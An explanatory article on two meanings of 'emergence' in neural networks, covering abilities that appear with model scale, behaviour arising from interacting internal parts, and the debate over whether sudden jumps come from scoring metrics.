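# Two meanings of emergence in neural networks: abilities that appear with scale and behaviour that arises from interacting parts

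## What "emergence" means when people speak of neural networks

A large or complex system shows emergence when it has properties that its components lack. Physicists, biologists and social scientists have long used the word. Researchers who study neural networks, especially the large language models behind today's chatbots, use it in two main ways. Some mean that an ability is missing from small models and present in larger ones. Others mean that a behaviour comes from parts inside one network working together, none of which produces it alone. These meanings rest on different comparisons and need different evidence, but people often switch between them, partly because both go back to the same 1972 essay.

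### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at what comes next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and large models have billions of them. Training starts with random parameter values, determined by a number called the seed, and gradually changes them so that the outputs fit the training data better, without anyone writing in facts or rules by hand.

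A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Loss measures how badly it does this. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. As developers use more parameters, data or computation, which they count in FLOPs (elementary arithmetic operations), average loss over a large body of text falls along smooth curves called scaling laws. Developers can therefore forecast a model's loss before they train it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and benchmark scores need not change as smoothly as loss.

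Most language models are transformers, a design that processes text in layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head spreads its weight over the tokens so far and draws information from those with the most weight. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, the intermediate values it computes. A circuit is a set of connected parts, such as several attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation. To learn what a part does, researchers disable it (ablation) or overwrite its values with values from another run or model (patching), and see how the output changes.

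### Emergence with scale

The first meaning involves comparing separate models of different scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition: an ability is emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones do not, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The last condition excludes an ability that improves steadily with scale but becomes useful only in the largest model, because extrapolation could have predicted it.

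The evidence for abilities that emerge with scale is a curve that plots the scores of fully trained models on some task against their scale. The score stays near random guessing over a range of sizes and then climbs well above it. Drawing this curve doesn't require examining the inside of a network, and Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, notes that this use of "emergence" implies nothing about internal mechanisms.

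Finding that a small model has the ability when properly tested would count against a claim of this kind, as would a correct forecast from small models. A curve can also have too few points to support any claim about its shape. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, observe that the commonly used model sizes go from 13 to 70 to more than 150 billion parameters, and they expect that adding models in between would make many of the sudden improvements look gradual. A smaller model that acquires the ability from better training data is a less clear case. Wei and colleagues accept that this can happen, since they do not treat the threshold as a fixed property of the ability. Such a model refutes the idea that the ability requires a certain scale, but not the observation that it appeared at that scale in one family of models.

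### Compositional emergence

The second meaning compares a whole with its parts, inside one network. The idea is older than computing. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, traces it to John Stuart Mill, who separated "mechanical" effects, which add up, from "chemical" ones, where the combination is something new. A simple piece of arithmetic makes the distinction measurable. Take two parts of a network, A and B, and let f be the network's score on a task when only the named parts of the pair are working and the rest of the network is intact. The interaction term is

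f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

Part A alone contributes f(A) − f(neither), and part B alone contributes f(B) − f(neither). If these contributions added up, the score with both parts would be f(neither) plus the two amounts, or f(A) + f(B) − f(neither). The interaction term is the actual score with both parts minus this additive prediction.

In an invented example, accuracy is 0.1 with neither part, 0.1 with either part alone and 0.9 with both. The additive prediction for both parts is 0.1, so the interaction, which is the actual score minus the prediction, is 0.8. The table includes this case and three other invented ones.

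| Invented case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Contributions add up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Either part is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Each helps, both help more | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Only the first case is compositional emergence in the strict sense, a behaviour that no part produces alone. A positive interaction is not enough, as the last case shows. Each part there triples the accuracy, so if we measure the logarithm of accuracy, the contributions add up exactly and the interaction disappears. In the first case, neither part does anything alone and the pair does a lot, so the interaction stays positive on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order, although its size changes.

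The evidence for compositional emergence therefore comes from interventions (ablation or patching), not from a curve over model sizes. The claim fails if one part alone restores the behaviour, or if the parts' separate contributions sum to the whole effect. It is weak if disabling any other part of similar size does the same damage, because the experiment then shows only that damaging the network impairs it. The claim always depends on how the researcher divides the network, since a "part" large enough to contain the whole circuit will produce the behaviour alone. Testing parts in pairs can also miss an interaction, because if a behaviour needs three parts, two of them show no interaction while the third is disabled.

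A behaviour that involves a large interaction can still be easy to explain. An electronic gate that switches on only when both inputs are on has the same pattern as the first row, and any engineer can explain it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) requires more than interaction for a behaviour to count as emergent. There must also be a new, simpler description of the network that still predicts what it does.

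### Three horizontal axes

Plots of emergence can look alike but have different horizontal axes. Some show model scale, with each point representing a separate network at the end of its training. Others show time within a single training run, so the points track one network as it learns. The third kind shows the number of interacting parts active in one trained model, as a researcher switches parts on or off without changing the model's parameters.

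The first two are easy to confuse, because the computation spent on training grows with both the number of parameters and the length of the run. A plot against FLOPs can therefore show many finished models or a single model at different points in training. The number of parameters also doesn't determine the computation used. Wei and colleagues point out that Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took similar computation to train. The literature mixes the axes too. Jacob Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) lists grokking among its examples of change with scale. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later succeeds on new ones. In the case he describes, small networks had perfect accuracy on their training data and almost none on test data after 1,000 steps. Test accuracy rose suddenly at around 100,000 steps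 and was close to perfect by a million, while the networks stayed the same size.

One recent experiment varied all three axes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, an open family of language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model receives a sequence of numbers followed by the beginning of the same sequence, and has to give the next number.

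- Along model scale, some of the smaller models never learned the task, depending on the seed, while all ten models learned it at each of the two largest sizes.
- Along training time, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different steps for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models.
- For the parts, the researchers took the last checkpoint before the jump and gave some of its attention heads the attention patterns of the checkpoint after it. The more heads they patched in this way, the more the probability of the correct answer rose. Two kinds of head were both necessary for the repetition task, one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token to copy.

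The last result comes from a network partway through training, but here too the other parameters stay fixed and only the number of working parts changes. Of the three results, it is also the closest to the invented example of two parts that need each other.

Larger networks usually have more attention heads, so model scale and the number of parts tend to rise together. Varying scale is still a different experiment from removing parts, because training a larger network produces a new system in which every parameter may differ, while disabling a head leaves the remaining parameters unchanged. A jump in performance in one experiment is not evidence of a jump in the other, so both need to be measured.

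### Anderson's essay and its two readings

Both meanings of emergence trace back to an essay about physics, Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe.

Anderson's argument begins with small molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The nitrogen slips back and forth through the base some 30 billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting direction, as the symmetry of the laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier again, flipping at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips. The laws are still symmetrical, but a chemist has to describe the sugar by a lopsided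 shape that the laws do not contain. Anderson called this broken symmetry and gave crystals and superconductors as its main examples.

Anderson's essay offers plenty of support for both meanings of emergence. On size, he writes that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably" displays a new symmetry, and he closes with Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. He also explains how a whole becomes "very different from the sum of its parts", which fits the meaning based on interacting parts. *Fifty years of 'More is different' (2022)*, an anniversary article, credits the essay with crystallizing the idea of emergence, although the word does not appear in the essay.

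Steinhardt brought Anderson's essay into the debate about AI in a January 2022 blog post. He defined emergence as qualitative change that arises from quantitative increases in scale, and kept the term "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp. Later that year, Wei and colleagues adapted his definition, cited Anderson as its root, and narrowed it to abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. Others read the essay differently. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" to refer to the new variables that describe the whole, which need not involve abrupt change. Ross McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to sociology, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts do not. In his view, nobody has established that discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for it. *A Limit Theory of Foundation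 Models* (2026) attributes to Anderson, in quotation marks, a definition of "emergent abilities" that is not in the essay. The wording closely matches a paraphrase by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

Anderson's essay supports both readings because in physics they largely coincide. A bigger crystal has more of the same interacting atoms, but a bigger neural network is a separately trained object, so scale or interaction can increase without the other. The essay gives weaker support for abrupt jumps than citations of it suggest. The molecules it describes slow down gradually, and Anderson places mathematically sharp transitions only in the limit of infinitely large systems.

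### Two broader uses

An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two definitions of emergence as related but distinct, though public debate tends to merge them. Under the first, every ability of a trained network is emergent, because people design only the network's simple structure and training algorithm, and its abilities come from billions of parameters that nobody set by hand. The second covers abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models scale up.

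The second claim is emergence with scale. The first is broader than compositional emergence, and too broad to distinguish one ability from another. Under it, a large model's success at three-digit addition is emergent, and so is a small model's behaviour when it gets the sum wrong. Rogers and Luccioni similarly note that the sense of emergence common in the study of complex systems fits a simple network for classifying the sentiment of a sentence as well as it fits the latest language model. To claim compositional emergence, one must also say which parts are involved and what happens when one of them is missing.

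A looser use applies the word to anything a model can do without explicit training for it. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of GPT-3, which could multiply two-digit numbers although nobody had trained it to, but does not distinguish this sense from emergence with scale or from the sense in Anderson's essay. This use depends on what the developers intended, not on a comparison with a smaller model or with a part. An ability can emerge with scale even if the model was explicitly trained for it. Wei and colleagues list eight-digit addition with written-out intermediate steps as emergent, although the researchers who studied it had trained the models directly to do it. Writing out the steps helped only in models above about 40 million parameters.

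Rogers and Luccioni consider two readings of "not explicitly trained for" and object to both. If it means that the training data contained nothing relevant to the ability, no one has the methods to show this for such a large corpus. If it means only that the developers did not know what the data contained, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. Their example is ChatGPT's plausible-looking but often illegal chess moves, which are unsurprising given how many records of chess games are online.

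## The view that abilities appear suddenly with scale

Wei and colleagues made the best-known case for emergence with scale, mostly using results that other teams had already published. Newer models score much higher. PaLM, Google's largest language model in 2022, solved 57% of the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark, while Berti and colleagues report 96.4% for the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models can do all the tasks described below, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the leading ones outscore PhD-level experts on a much harder set of science questions. The dispute is about how such abilities appear as models grow. The 2022 definition is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, but notes that others dispute that the abilities appear suddenly.

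### The definition

Steinhardt defined emergence as qualitative change that comes from greater scale, a definition that covers far more than language models. One of his examples is uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed densely together. Another is the division of labour, which spread gradually as human populations became larger and denser. Wei and colleagues narrowed the idea to language models, and in their central sentence they required only that an ability be "not present in smaller models" but present in larger ones.

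As CSET points out, that sentence mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper depends on both. Read literally, it would also cover a professional basketball player's skills, which the player lacked at age five and developed gradually. Wei and colleagues rule out gradual cases by requiring a curve that is flat before it rises. They treat unpredictability as a consequence, since extrapolating from the flat part would not predict the rise. This is true of extrapolating the score, but some other measurement on small models might still have predicted the rise.

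### How to read a scaling curve

Each scaling curve follows a family of models that one developer trained in several sizes. The horizontal axis usually shows training computation on a logarithmic scale, so each step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor. The paper's compute figures correspond to about six operations per parameter for each training token. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the version with 13 billion parameters took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, and the full version with 175 billion parameters took 3.1 × 10²³.

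Most of the tests use few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples and then answers a new question, without any change to its parameters. "Near-random" means the score that guessing would earn, which is 25% with four options, 50% with two, and practically zero when the model has to produce a number or a word. On an emergent task, scores stay close to that level, often while computation grows a hundredfold or more, and then rise above it.

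Few models were tested in the range where the rises occur. The two largest versions of GPT-3 differ in computation by a factor of 14, and those of Gopher and Chinchilla, two model families from DeepMind, differ by factors of 43 and 66. A published threshold is the size of the smallest tested model that succeeded, so the real threshold could lie anywhere between that size and the next smaller one tested.

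### Arithmetic, exams and word meanings

Arithmetic was among the earliest examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 problems each, with credit only for exact answers. The full model got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, but only about a quarter of the four-digit problems. The 13-billion-parameter version solved half of the two-digit problems and scored below 10% on everything else. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers searched the training data for the three-digit problems, written in two common ways, and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers also came from a failure to carry a one, which suggests that the model was calculating incorrectly rather than recalling answers.

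Wei and colleagues plot a related test, which combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. GPT-3 stays close to zero until it jumps at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA, Google's model, does so until about 10²³ (68 billion). The size of the jump at 13 billion depends on the test. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, put GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition at under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. On these figures, accuracy begins to rise noticeably at 13 billion, but most of the gain comes at larger sizes. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, count the 13-billion model as the end of the flat stretch.

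MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs, or roughly 10 billion parameters in size, do no better than guessing on average. Those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs do far better. Ganguli and colleagues report that Gopher scored under 30% in its versions below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Chinchilla also did far better than guessing, with similar computation but only 70 billion parameters, so the thresholds look very different depending on whether scale is measured by computation or parameters. Wei and colleagues also plot MMLU scores against how well each model predicts Wikipedia text, and get a curve of similar shape. They advise treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

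The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat scaling curve can mislead. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, which is chance, and its developers tried several phrasings without success. They suspected the model's design or its training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. PaLM rose above chance without that change. Like GPT-3, it predicts text from left to right, but it had 540 billion parameters and was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about eight times GPT-3's computation. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, trained with roughly as much computation as GPT-3, did not rise above chance.

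The case shows that a flat curve is poor evidence of a permanent limit, but it gives no reason to expect any particular flat curve to rise. Wei and colleagues accept that some abilities may never emerge and that others may emerge and then level off.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

The paper extends the definition from tasks to techniques. A technique is emergent if it does nothing for small models, or makes them worse, and helps large ones. The main example is chain-of-thought prompting, where the solved examples in the prompt include the working as well as the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight such examples by hand and compared them with ordinary prompts. These are some of their results on GSM8K:

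| Model | Parameters | Correct, answer only (%) | Correct, with working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and scored lower than when they answered directly. In the largest LaMDA model, writing out the reasoning before the answer seems to be what raises accuracy. Its accuracy stayed between 5.4% and 6.4% when it wrote only an equation before answering, wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or gave the reasoning after the answer.

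There is no single size at which the technique starts to help. Wei, Wang and colleagues put it at around 100 billion parameters, but the technique had already tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K at 62 billion. Even the 8-billion PaLM improved on MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, from 26.2% to 30.5%. The largest LaMDA did worse with the technique on a set of algebra questions. The threshold in FLOPs is also uncertain. Stanford HAI's article gives 10²² for grade-school problems, while Wei and colleagues give 10²³. LaMDA's results fit either figure because the test included no LaMDA model between 8 and 68 billion parameters.

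The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses step-by-step prompting to illustrate emergent capabilities. In its example, performance at adding large numbers jumped when the prompt changed, rather than improving gradually with scale. Wei and colleagues instead compare models of different sizes to find the size at which step-by-step prompting begins to help.

### How common the pattern is

A few striking curves might not be representative, so two of the paper's co-authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand according to the shape of their curves. Their lists give the following totals.

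| Pattern across model sizes | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Emergent only with PaLM | 42 |
| Flat, with no model better than chance | 45 |
| Other (too few questions, no relation to scale and so on) | 40 |

About a third of the tasks, 67 in all, are emergent by this count, which is too many to dismiss as oddities. The share of emergent tasks was highest in analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Surprisingly, it was relatively low among tasks with the keywords "arithmetic" and "mathematics". Wei and colleagues found no clear trend across the kinds of task.

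Sorting curves by eye leaves room for disagreement, as the co-authors acknowledge, because "near-random" has no fixed cut-off. The BIG-Bench researchers had instead calculated numerical scores for linearity, which is how steadily performance rises with model size, and "breakthroughness", which is how far success comes only past a certain size. Berti and colleagues list detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic as tasks with high breakthroughness. Wei and colleagues classify the element task as smooth and the other two as emergent. The BIG-Bench researchers also noticed that such leaps disappeared when they used smoother metrics with partial credit.

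Whether an ability seems to emerge with scale also depends on the choice of models and prompts. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, Gopher scored at chance until its largest version, which scored more than 20% above chance. Wei and colleagues list this as emergence, but they also list a BIG-Bench task of the same name among those where models beat chance and scale made no difference. They count unscrambling words as emergent too, based on prompts with two solved examples. OpenAI's researchers had given GPT-3 a hundred examples on similar word puzzles and mostly saw smooth improvement with size.

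### The paper's own qualifications

Wei and colleagues do not treat thresholds as fixed, and they give examples of smaller models that succeed where larger ones fail. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, although PaLM was trained with slightly less computation than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Possible reasons include differences in design and better training data, which had more code and more languages, but nobody had tested these factors one at a time. Thresholds also fall as methods improve. Fine-tuning on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

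They also note that the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden. If a model gets credit only for a perfect answer, gains on each part of a long answer may not show up in the score until nearly all the parts are right. They consider this at best an incomplete explanation, because scores on multiple-choice tasks jump as well, and because on three tasks with written answers the jump appeared under every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including some that give partial credit. Critics later made the metric their main argument, and Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*.

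The most important qualification to this view comes from an experiment by Wei and colleagues, who measured the loss on correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks that were emergent for LaMDA. In models up to about 27 billion parameters, the loss kept improving on all six tasks while the ordinary scores stayed near chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, they also tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers, which changed together in the smaller models and separated at the scale where accuracy rose. A model's choice depends on which option it rates highest, so a change that affects all the options alike doesn't alter the choice. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve may be noisy.

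The small models were therefore getting better at these tasks even though their scores did not improve, so "not present in smaller models" has to mean "not present in the score". Wei and colleagues still call the tasks emergent, because they could not predict from the improving loss at what scale the score would rise sharply. Their claim is thus about forecasting, and a method that predicted the rise from small models would undermine it without changing any of the measured scores.

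Abilities could appear suddenly even if loss over all text improves smoothly. One task is a tiny part of everything a language model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss hardly moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

### A claim about behaviour

Wei and colleagues say their subject is emergence in model behaviour, which they call one of several types of emergence in language research. They also offer some guesses about what happens inside the models. A task that takes a certain number of sequential steps might need at least a proportional number of layers, and a test of knowledge might need enough parameters to store the facts. Either requirement could produce a threshold, but they test neither, and they say there are few compelling explanations for why abilities emerge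 as they do.

They also suggest an experiment that would connect the two meanings of emergence. Researchers would build an artificial task from several sub-tasks, measure how performance on each sub-task improves with scale, and check whether the whole ability appears when the sub-tasks are combined. Scaling curves for finished benchmarks cannot show this. Berti and colleagues find that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not yet been tested for an internal mechanism.

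## The view that the jumps come from the metric

Wei and colleagues accepted that a strict score can make gradual improvement look sudden, but thought this only partly explained the jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that models improve gradually with scale and that the sudden rise comes from how researchers score them. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to AIhub's 2024 interview with Miranda.

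Schaeffer and colleagues dispute some of the previously reported cases of emergent abilities, a narrower claim than their paper's title suggests. They define an emergent ability as a sharp and unpredictable change in a model family's outputs on a particular task. They accept that larger models perform better, and they do not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

### From smooth loss to a sudden rise

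The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for instance as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The power law is only an illustration, and any smooth fall would do. The probability p that the model gives to the correct token is then exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1.

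Suppose a metric gives credit for an answer of L tokens only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p and errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of full credit is about p^L. A gentler metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Ignoring additions and deletions, it averages about L(1 − p), the number of tokens times the chance that each is wrong. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics compare as follows.

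| Chance p of a correct token | Loss per token | Chance that all five are correct | Expected edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If a model gets each token right with independent probability p, its accuracy on a five-token answer is the probability that all five tokens are right. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds one correct token on average, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but accuracy rises by 14 percentage points in the first case and 42 in the second. For longer answers, the rise comes later. With 20 tokens, accuracy is only 12% when p is 0.9, but 82% when p is 0.99. The same models can therefore show a gradual curve on short answers and a steep one on long answers.

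The formula p^L assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not really independent, but justify the formula because its curves resemble the published ones. If errors tend to fall on the same answers, accuracy is higher than p^L. In the extreme case, where the tokens of an answer are either all right or all wrong, accuracy equals p and the extra steepness disappears. The argument also assumes that loss falls smoothly on the task in question, which scaling laws for average loss do not guarantee.

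### Thresholds and small test sets

Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. Wei and colleagues had cited jumps on such tests as a reason to doubt that the metric fully explained the pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the usual score is a step function, which gives the model 1 if it assigns the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, the score stays at 0 as the probability of the correct one rises from 0.40 to 0.49, then jumps to 1 when the probability reaches 0.51. At the same three probabilities, the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, changes gradually from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better).

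In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The comparison fits a single question better than a whole benchmark. If a model family passes the threshold on different questions at very different sizes, the average score will rise gradually. The average rises sharply only if the models pass the threshold on many questions at about the same size.

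Small test sets make progress look even more sudden. A test with n questions cannot produce a score between zero and 1/n. When p, the chance of getting each token right, is 0.3, a model gets all five tokens right about once in 400 attempts. It would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, but would get about five right on a test of 2,000. An all-or-nothing metric keeps early scores close to zero, and a small test often records them as exactly zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention the shortage of large models, which leaves few points on the steep part of the curve.

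### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on arithmetic in GPT-3 and its instruction-trained versions, because outsiders could query these models. The models came in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

The researchers first kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the metric. Performance on targets of four or five digits showed the familiar jump when measured by exact accuracy, but improved steadily with model size when measured by token edit distance. In line with the formulas, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target grew longer, while edit distance worsened roughly in proportion to length.

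They then kept accuracy as the metric and generated more test questions. With the larger test, every model in the family scored above chance, including the smallest. This is stronger evidence than the rescoring result, because models that had seemed to lack the ability showed it even under the strict metric. The rescoring result is suggestive, but four model sizes are too few to establish whether a curve is smooth or jumps.

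### Which metrics show jumps

The outputs of most other model families were not public, so the second test used published results from BIG-Bench. If an ability really appears suddenly in a model family, the jump should show up under any reasonable metric, whereas jumps created by the metric should cluster under a few metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps with a formula from the BIG-Bench researchers, which divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes. Scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.80 give a value of 80, while an even rise over the same range gives about 3. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Because a high value only suggests a jump, they also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. In that list, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two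 of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The 92% figure would mean little if these were just the most common metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so jumps could have appeared under other metrics too. They also warn that some apparent jumps would arise from noise alone, because there are so many combinations to check. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, which makes close to 90,000 combinations (they give about a million).

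Wei and colleagues had an apparent counterexample in three tasks with written answers, which jumped even under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that some of those metrics can themselves produce jumps. BLEU, for instance, compares sequences of one to four words in the answer with those in a reference text, and combines the four results by multiplying them. A three-word answer can therefore score zero even if it matches its reference exactly, because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, another measure of overlap, both fell steeply as the error rate per token rose slightly. This weakens the counterexample, but the same tasks also jumped under BLEURT, which the simulations do not cover.

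The researchers could also examine the LaMDA family directly, because BIG-Bench includes its outputs. They chose tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored the outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

However, a smoothly improving Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is learning the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection by comparing two models that ignore the question. Suppose that each question has four options and that the correct answers are spread evenly among them. A model that always assigns 100% to the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always assigns 25% to each option gets a better score of 0.75. Some of the smooth gains of small models may therefore come from dropping unjustified confidence.

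### Jumps made on purpose

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to vision models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities, and tried to produce some by changing only the metric. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the count rose sharply with network size, much like the published curves.

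They did the same with transformers that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with model size, but a jump appeared when the models got credit only for classifying three characters in a row correctly. A similar rule produced a jump in an older type of network that reads handwritten digits, especially when the plot showed few model sizes.

Miranda told AIhub that this works like an intervention, in which the researcher changes one variable and sees the effect. It proves that a metric alone can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth. Determining whether a given jump in a language model arose that way requires evidence about that model and task, such as the GPT-3 results.

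### Whether the strict score is the one that matters

The most common reply is that people want correct answers. In his blog post, Jason Wei grants that some tasks improve smoothly under softer metrics, but denies that this makes the jumps unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be of little use, and the amount would be arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, counts wrong tokens and does not measure how far off the number is, so if each digit is one token, 98 is as close to 38 as 37 is. CSET notes that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all.

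Miranda told AIhub that teachers don't mark students this way. A pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, and nobody concludes that the pupil can't do arithmetic. He advises researchers to decide which metric they care about, then look for a similar but less sharp one. The paper says that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that its authors know of no studies on whether human judgment has such a threshold.

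The two sides are mostly answering different questions. If a product is useless until its answers are fully correct, its usefulness can rise suddenly, whatever metric researchers use. But that rise is not evidence that the model itself changed suddenly. In reply, Wei defends the practical importance of the jumps but does little to rebut the view that they come from the metric.

### Whether smooth metrics give a forecast

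Emergence with scale also requires that nobody could have foreseen the jump from smaller models. The paper's critics have a stronger case on this point. CSET notes that researchers developed the smooth metrics only after they discovered the jumps, so it was unclear whether such metrics could predict a jump in advance. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper does not explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. In her view, the abilities therefore remain unpredictable.

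The formula suggests a way to forecast accuracy from loss. Suppose a small model has a loss of 0.69 per token on some task and a model ten times larger has 0.35. If the loss halves again with the next tenfold increase, it will be about 0.17, and accuracy on five-token answers will rise from 18% to a little over 40%. Wei agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it allowed forecasts like this, but when he wrote his reply he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth metric could do so.

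Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon supplied some evidence of a different kind in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They shared Wei's objection to changing the metric, so they kept pass-or-fail scoring but measured success much more finely. A model answered the same question up to 100,000 times, until it had succeeded once or twice, and they estimated its success rate from the number of attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded at rates around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size.

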